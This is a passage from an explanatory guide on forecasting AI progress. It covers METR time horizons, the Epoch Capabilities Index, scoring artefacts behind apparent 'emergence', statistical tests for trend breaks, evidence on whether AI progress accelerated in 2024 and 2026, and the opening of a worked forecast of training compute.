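A working week is well beyond the old suite's 16-hour limit, so a forecaster should not just add the new value to the end of the old series. Some models need to be tested on both suites. If they score 20% higher on the new suite, the forecaster should remove that 20% before calculating growth. Otherwise, if the quantity doubles every four months, the difference would look like an extra month of progress. This correction assumes that the ratio between the suites is the same for weak and strong models.

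### Whether the tasks resemble the work

METR's task suite covers a narrow range of work. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work in a follow-up study, it found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons doubled every four months in both software and screen-based computer use, computer use would lag 21 to 27 months behind.

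Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people circulating the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects the idea that an 8-hour horizon means AI can automate jobs. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear criterion for success, which makes them more like work for a new contractor than for an employee who knows the project. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their results dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

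The sample may also favour AI in a way that is hard to fix. Developers can train a model on any task that a computer can grade, so a benchmark of such tasks tends to overstate performance elsewhere. OpenAI's tests of models on paid freelance programming jobs give another reason for caution. The models' success rate did not correlate with a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes. The METR author who reports this result still doesn't know why.

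Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark forecasts with data on how models perform on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons Naam infers from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure is roughly 12 minutes and Google's is roughly 9 minutes.

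The size of that gap is doubtful. The 26.7 hours comes from converting Epoch AI's index into hours, not from a METR measurement, and it lies in the range METR calls unreliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to flawed tasks. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible as written, no model can reach 80% success at any task length. But the gap's direction is well supported. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and Newsroom America describes similar weaknesses in METR's new tests. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

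In its replies, METR concedes most of the criticism about levels but defends the growth rate. The METR author argues that the original paper's most important result was the slope of the long-run trend, because errors in individual horizons are small compared with growth over several orders of magnitude. That defence works for software tasks like METR's, but it does not show that performance on messy work is improving at the same rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend, though four months is too short a record to settle the question.

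### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks, so that new tests can take over when models reach the top of old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. This resembles METR's curve, but the difficulty comes from the models' own results instead of human times.

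Suppose two benchmarks each have an α of 0.1. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty and 88% when its ability is 20 points higher. On the older benchmark, model A scores 50% and model B scores 88%, so B is 20 points above A. On the newer one, B scores 50% and model C scores 88%, so C is 20 points above B. The index can therefore place C 40 points above A, although no benchmark was run on both. C would have scored 98% on the older benchmark, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

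The comparison depends on models like B that have taken both tests. If B did unusually badly on the newer test, perhaps because of a formatting problem, C would seem further ahead of A than it is.

Stretching or shifting the scale would fit the benchmark results equally well, so Epoch AI fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models' scores can change when Epoch adds results. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1 in data from September 2026, while Lee gives it 162 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. One point is about a month of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, so a forecaster should take every score from the same download.

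The mix of benchmarks matters more. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. If Epoch added several mathematics benchmarks, the index might appear to rise faster because its definition of ability had changed.

### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to claims that progress is speeding up. Such claims need a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI ability. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but a small increase in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one.

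An invented series shows why this matters. Three models score 130, 144 and 158 on an index, one year apart. The other two rows rescale the same scores without changing the order:

| Scale | First model | Second | Third | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 130 | 144 | 158 | 14 | 14 |
| Doubling every 10 points | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Square root of points above 130 | 0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

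Progress is steady on the first scale, accelerates on the second and slows on the third. The logistic formula singles out the first scale only because someone assumed a logistic curve.

The objection is much stronger against gradual acceleration than against a sudden change of pace. If a series climbs at 6 points a year and then abruptly at 14, any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same amount, so their ratio stays at 14 to 6. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt change in the ECI, though it makes the distance between GPT-4 and a 2026 model hard to interpret.

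A sharp bend can still mislead if the benchmarks changed around the same time, or if it appears only for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that the measures showing a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers easily. High ECI scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks, although they had the two highest scores.

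### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

By 2022 researchers had reported many "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring method.

Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer then has an expected score of q¹⁰:

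| Accuracy per digit | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, while the chance of a perfect answer stays close to zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would usually score zero, and a forecaster might conclude that they had no ability.

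Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They then produced artificial jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing strict enough scoring rules.

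Jason Wei, who had co-written the best-known paper on emergence, replied that people often need an exact answer. A bank, for example, can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) then found, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training error fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. Scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. A forecaster can use the smoother score to anticipate a jump and the strict one to estimate when a system will become useful.

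METR also gives no partial credit, but it reports the length of task at which success reaches 50%, which makes the effect easier to handle. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of human work. It will complete half of the tasks that take 6.6 hours, so its horizon is 6.6 hours. Cutting the hourly risk to 1% raises the horizon to 69 hours. The hourly success rate rises only from 90% to 99%, but the horizon grows about tenfold, which matters more to someone with a long task to delegate.

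### Progress relative to which algorithm

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the reduction in computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. An earlier estimate put the improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, or 2.5x per year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular innovations by removing important ones from small models, one at a time, and measuring how much efficiency each contributed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5x per year.

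Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, with different amounts of computing power and found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size. Accounting for this let them explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

A simplified calculation shows how scale alone can produce a trend. Suppose an old and a new algorithm perform equally well at one unit of training compute, and above that scale the old one needs C^1.2 units to match what the new one achieves with C. The new algorithm's advantage is the ratio of the two, C^0.2, which is tenfold at 100,000 units and a hundredfold at 10 billion. If developers increase training compute 5x per year, the measured advantage grows 1.38x per year even if neither algorithm changes.

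The result also depends on the baseline. Comparing today's models with an LSTM counts the transformer's growing advantage as continuing progress, while comparing them with an early transformer does not. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. A company that trains small models should therefore not use the rate of progress measured at the frontier. Extrapolating that rate also assumes that training compute will keep growing.

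### Checks before believing a change of slope

A forecaster who sees a trend bend should first check whether the measure changed around that date. If METR added tasks, corrected its software or changed how it handles cheating that month, the forecaster needs results for the same models under both versions. A version history like METR's makes this easy, but news charts rarely include one.

The next check is to refit the trend without values near the end of the range, such as horizons above 16 hours for METR's old suite. If the bend disappears, it depended on the least reliable data, though this doesn't show that growth stayed constant. With benchmark percentages, the forecaster should look at how many questions the leading models still get wrong, and whether those questions have correct answers. Scores on a benchmark with 2% faulty questions will appear to plateau at 98%.

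Changing one choice at a time can also show when a bend in the trend depends on the method. The forecaster can use an 80% threshold instead of 50%, give partial credit, change the baseline or drop a family of tasks. But METR's 50% and 80% horizons are not independent evidence, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has two parameters. A flatter fit raises one horizon while lowering the other.

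A stricter test is to simulate models whose ability grows at a constant rate, give them the same tasks and scoring rules as the real models, and fit the trend in the usual way. If the simulated series often bends as much as the real one, the measurement alone could explain the bend. This test would catch the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, provided the simulation included it.

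A second measure is the best protection against problems that nobody thought to simulate, but it must use different tasks. Two indexes built from automatically graded programming problems can change slope at the same time because developers have started training on such problems. Companies' records of completed work would be more independent, although Naam's comparison shows how much their definitions of a task and of success can differ from a benchmark's.

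## Testing whether the trend has changed

A bend in a trend may be due to chance, even when the measure has stayed the same. If the bend is real, the forecaster has to decide whether progress jumped once and returned to its old pace, settled at a new pace, or began to accelerate continuously.

### A jump, a new slope or steady acceleration

Suppose an index has been rising by 6 points a year and stands at 100. Two years later it stands at 120, although the old trend would have put it at 112. Each row of the table explains the extra 8 points differently:

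| What happened | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 8 points in the first year | 114 | 120 | 126 | 138 |
| New slope of 10 points a year | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 |
| Steady acceleration (100 + 6t + 2t²) | 108 | 120 | 136 | 180 |

The three rows differ by at most 6 points in year 1, which measurement error could easily hide, but by 42 points in year 5. The jump brings every later threshold forward by 16 months, the time the old trend would have needed to gain 8 points. With the new slope, the lead keeps growing, and by year 5 the old trend would need another 40 months to reach the same level.

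If the index is the logarithm of a quantity, such as METR's time horizon, a jump in the index multiplies every later forecast of that quantity by the same number, while a change in its slope alters the growth factor, so the effect compounds over time.

### Testing a date chosen in advance

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date. The forecaster fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared errors, then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up theirs. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better than chance would explain:

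F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)],

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors for one line, S₂ the sum for two lines, n the number of observations and k the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2.

Suppose there are 20 observations, and the squared errors add up to 150 for one line and 100 for two. Then F = (50/2) / (100/16) = 4.0. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.63 only 5% of the time, so the forecaster concludes that the trend broke. The test detects a change in level, slope or both. To find out which changed, the forecaster can fit two lines with the same slope but different levels, or two lines that must meet at the break, and see how much worse each pair fits than the two unrestricted lines.

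### Testing a date found by searching

Chow's threshold is valid only if the date of the suspected change comes from outside the data, such as the day a new law took effect. Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed calculating the statistic at every possible date and taking the largest value. But the largest of many values tends to be high even when the trend hasn't changed. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

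Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are far from independent, which makes the right threshold hard to calculate. Donald Andrews worked it out in 1993. For a relation with two coefficients, when the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample, the 5% threshold is about 5.9 in large samples, compared with 3.0 for a date known in advance. The F of 4.0 therefore counts as a break if the forecaster knew the date beforehand, but not if they searched for it, which includes spotting a bend on a chart and then testing that date.

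Andrews's table does not strictly apply to trend lines, because it assumes that the explanatory variable has no trend, and time has one. The forecaster can get a suitable threshold by simulating thousands of series that have no break, finding the largest F across the possible break dates in each, and taking the value that 5% of these largest F's exceed.

A bigger problem is that both tests assume each error is independent of the last. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a shock stays in the series, so fitted slopes change even when the underlying rate is constant. A safer test compares the average yearly change before and after the date. The standard error of the difference is K√(1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where K is the typical yearly fluctuation and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of changes on each side. For solar modules, K was 0.15, so with five changes on each side the standard error is 0.095. An average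 yearly fall of 0.10 would have to become about 0.29, or turn into a rise, before the test could detect a break.

### Charging for extra parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, compares curves by adding a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + p·ln n,

where S is the sum of squared errors and p the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest BIC wins.

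In the same example, replacing one line with two lowers the first term by 20·ln(150/100) = 8.1. The two extra coefficients add a penalty of 2·ln 20 = 6.0, so the BIC favours a break at a known date. If the forecaster also estimated the date, the third extra parameter raises the penalty to 9.0, and the BIC favours the single line. Unlike Chow's test, the BIC can also compare curves of different kinds, such as a broken line and an exponential. But it measures fit only on the data used to estimate the curves.

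### Forecasting from past dates

An expanding-window back-test measures how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. The forecaster fits every curve to the earliest data, predicts what came next and records the errors. They then add one observation, refit and repeat until the data run out. The usual summary is the root mean square error, which weights large misses heavily. A curve with enough parameters to follow every past fluctuation will fit well but usually predict badly.

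The method needs a long record, because a short one yields few forecasts, and those overlap. It also can't remove hindsight from the choice of curves. A forecaster who knows that growth changed in 2024 will include a curve that allows for it, which someone working in 2023 might not have considered.

### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran such a back-test on four measures of AI ability. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 by adding a result for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The other two were indexes Epoch built, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

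It fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | one jump and one change of slope |
| Broken line | one line, or two joined at a date, chosen by BIC | at most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
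| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, the single line represents exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve represents growth much faster than exponential.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding each record until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between consecutive records.

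The daily versions matter because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a company's best model improves by 12 points a year, and the company releases it each January. The best public score stays at 0 throughout the first year. In the second year the company switches to monthly releases, so the score climbs from 12 to 23 and averages 17.5. The yearly average has risen by 17.5 points instead of 12, although the company improved at the same pace. In the third year the average rises by 12 again. Drawing straight lines between releases removes the effect, because the yearly averages are then 6, 18 and 30.

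For each combination, Epoch fitted the curves to an initial window, which ended in June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for the time horizon, then expanded the window one observation at a time. It chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months. Longer forecast periods would have tested forecasting ability better but left too few forecasts. To test each ranking, Epoch removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve came first.

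Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onward. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best. Reasoning models had jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so 2024 brought both a jump and a new slope. This conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data. But several accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

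WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

The WeirdML result is a reason to be careful with the other three measures, which mostly test programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. The three measures also cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

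The cause of the break is less certain than the break itself. Around the time the first reasoning models appeared, developers also increased the computing power models use to answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Splitting the data by date can't separate the effects of these changes.

The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated a 90% speed-up in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% speed-up in the time horizon to October. A sudden jump in ECI scores could explain the early date, because a model that requires the two trend lines to meet would place the break before the jump. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of just over 3 points would make the estimated break five months too early.

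### Choosing between the long and the recent slope

METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run and about every four months since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gave a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

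The table applies these rates to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the expanded suite.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth factor | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3x per year | 18 hours |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 3.9x per year | 22 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6x per year | 26 hours |
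| 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5x per year | 38 hours |
| Since 2023, expanded suite | 131 days | 6.9x per year | 45 hours |

Cotra had to choose between these slopes in January 2026, two weeks before the expanded suite came out. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

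A few weeks after Ajeya Cotra made her forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, half of what she had predicted for December. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She also gave a reason to expect acceleration. A one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide among several workers, but a month-long project divides fairly easily, so an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any length.

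To grow from 12 hours to 100 by December, the horizon would have had to double about every three and a half months, faster than in any row of the table. In November 2026, METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, it is close to the 37 hours that the 131-day doubling time gives for a year after Opus 4.5, and more than twice the 17 or 18 hours that the long-run rate gives. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks again, and newer models may have longer horizons.

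On this evidence, the January forecast gave too little weight to the recent slope, and the revised forecast gave too much to a single new point. Extrapolating at the 131-day rate would have predicted just under 8 hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate from the curve that Barry found most accurate on unseen tasks is a little over 8 hours, so the February surprise may have been mostly measurement error.

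### Curves that agree on the past

Choosing a window still leaves the shape of the curve open. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results from METR's expanded suite, with models up to GPT-5.2. All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they give very different dates for longer tasks:

| Curve for ability | Average date for one-month tasks | Average date for 125-year tasks |
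|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The straight line, which means exponential growth in hours, has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). That interval assumes the straight line is right, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about 2030. A second model was a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The estimated date barely moved from the analyst's starting assumption, which means the data provided almost no information about it.

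A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of these alternatives would fit the early years badly. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. But more years of data help only if the same process produced all of the data. With the older models included, the data had a visible kink that no smooth curve followed well, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

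The choice between these curves has little effect on a forecast one year ahead, but it affects a predicted date in the 2030s more than anything in the data does. A forecaster should therefore give the date for each plausible curve and the weight assigned to each.

### A one-time catch-up or a lasting rate

Some forecasters expected the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 to end once compute for reinforcement learning could no longer grow faster than total training compute. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows 5x per year, while the share that goes to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35x per year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth in reinforcement learning compute has to fall back towards 5x per year. If ability follows that compute, progress slows again, although the earlier gains remain.

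Others expected the faster rate to last, because developers would find further training methods or because AI would speed up the research itself. The two rates lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 475 hours at the end of 2028, or nearly three months of full-time work, while a four-month doubling time gives about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half.

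Growth in the ECI has not slowed so far. In Epoch AI's data, the first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024. After two years, growth of 14 points a year would bring the best score to 164.6, while the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models would bring it to 148.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Forecasts of a return to the slower pace in early 2026 were wrong, but it could still happen in 2027.

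The ECI also shows no sign of a second speed-up, but data from Anthropic do show signs of one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records and unreleased models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3x to 3x. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

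According to Mowshowitz, one could argue from public models alone that Anthropic's Mythos models brought a single jump and the pace stayed the same, but this is hard to sustain once internal models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the same index and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data well. If the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, it would rise by about 25 points over the next year under the jump model and about 30 under a doubled slope.

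*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation in a late 2026 comment that looks at each company separately. It points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once and then led the field. On this reading, Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, and no AI contribution to research is needed to explain the break.

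The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should stay where it is. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, Anthropic's slope should keep rising and OpenAI's should break a second time. The steady ECI fits the first explanation better. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks, while mathematics mostly determines Epoch's at the top end. A speed-up in programming could then show up in Anthropic's index but hardly in Epoch's.

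### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI has become more useful to researchers, the rate of discovery should also have changed. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for trend breaks in public records outside AI benchmarks. It tested every series for a break in January 2026, which avoids choosing the date where each one bends most.

Reports of software vulnerabilities changed most. The last column converts the 2026 counts to a yearly rate:

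| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

These figures count reported flaws, so they depend on how hard people looked as well as how good their tools were. Companies spent heavily on the search in 2026. Serious flaws increased less than minor ones. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose by 45%, but the number known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. The 45% rise would badly mislead anyone forecasting damage from cyberattacks, although flaws can be exploited months or years after they are disclosed.

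In mathematics, METR found a probable acceleration that was hard to measure. New combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries. The mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems offers a cleaner count. Thirteen of its problems had dated solutions from 2019 to 2025. In the roughly eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, mathematicians and AI systems settled two more and half of a third. If those count as three, a steady rate of 13 in seven years would produce at least that many in eight months about one time in eight, so this evidence alone is far too weak to establish a change in the trend. Lists of the most famous problems, such as Hilbert's, have too few dated solutions to show any change of pace.

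METR found no clear change in trend in any of seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from software alone, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi, a program for solving optimisation problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. In a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems contributed five of the improvements, but these accounted for only a small share of the total gain in speed.

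METR calls the lack of acceleration somewhat puzzling, because AI systems had set records on individual optimisation problems. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and a record that few people try to beat can remain unchanged while the tools improve. So the note neither confirms nor rules out the feedback that METR later suspected at Anthropic.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

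The trend in pretraining loss, a measure that leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, broke in 2026. Before a language model learns to solve problems or follow instructions, its developer trains it to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

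*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

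The ratio is sensitive to small errors in the earlier slope because that slope is so close to zero. If loss had fallen by 0.044 a year before the break, the ratio would be only 3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the early slope could be wrong because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be corrected for this. If the new tokens are 10% longer, a model that predicts each character as well as before would have a higher loss per token, say 0.55 instead of 0.50, which would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate. The sample of code was also small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, and a change of tokens in 2024 can't by itself explain a steep fall in 2026.

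gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the break but reads it as a catch-up. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. On this view the flat period and the steep one belong together. Loss fell by about 0.07 up to the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it, an average of roughly 0.05 a year since late 2022. A forecaster would then expect a fall of about 0.05 over the next year once the catch-up ends, compared with 0.156 from the recent slope.

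Anthropic's record can help separate the two readings, since OpenAI's past difficulties should not affect it. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data, describes a large drop in loss for an unreleased model from November and a clear gain in ability over Anthropic's best public model. This counts somewhat against an explanation specific to OpenAI, but one model is not enough to establish a slope.

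Loss also helps explain what happened in 2024. According to Mowshowitz, it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. The clearest example is in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Non-reasoning models, which improved by 6 points a year, would have taken more than three and a half years to make that gain.

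The two measures therefore departed from their trends at different times. In 2024 the ECI began rising faster while loss stayed nearly flat, and in 2026 loss began improving faster while the ECI kept its slope. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts text better but gains less from long chains of reasoning could improve sharply in loss but only at the usual pace on benchmarks. Another possibility is that gains from pretraining are replacing slowing gains from reinforcement learning, which would keep the ECI on its trend line even if the catch-up view was right about reinforcement learning.

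Someone forecasting benchmark performance for 2027 should therefore start from the ECI's slope since 2024. The fall in loss is a reason to raise the upper end of the forecast range, but not to multiply the ECI's slope by seven, because the ECI has not shown a matching change.

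## Working through a whole forecast: AI compute

Suppose that in December 2026 a regulator asks how large the largest AI training run will be in early 2028, and how much AI compute will exist by then. A forecaster first has to make both questions precise. The first becomes "How many FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, will it have taken to train the most compute-intensive model published by 31 March 2028?" This wording sets training compute as the metric, limits the question to the frontier, and lets anyone look up the answer afterwards. The second question is about a stock, the total capacity in H100-equivalents of all AI chips in operation on that date.

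The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models may well have used more, but data on closed models have been scarce since early 2025. A forecast that starts from Grok 4 has to cover 2.73 years.

### Six growth rates from one database

In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trends to its compute estimates for 333 notable models. The last column below starts from Grok 4 and applies each rate until the end of March 2028:

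| Models counted | Period | Growth factor (90% interval) | Forecast, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x–4.6x) | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x–5.7x) | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Running top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Running top ten, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x (2.8x–4.1x) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
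| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x–12.2x) | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |
| Running top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x (3.1x–7.3x) | 4.0 × 10²⁸ |

The highest forecast is 18 times the lowest. The intervals reflect little of this difference because each is calculated as if the choices in its row were correct.

The running top ten grew faster than notable models overall, partly because the full list includes many small academic systems whose developers never tried to keep up with the largest models. The number of notable models with known compute has also grown by 18% a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so a model now has to beat more rivals to enter the top ten.

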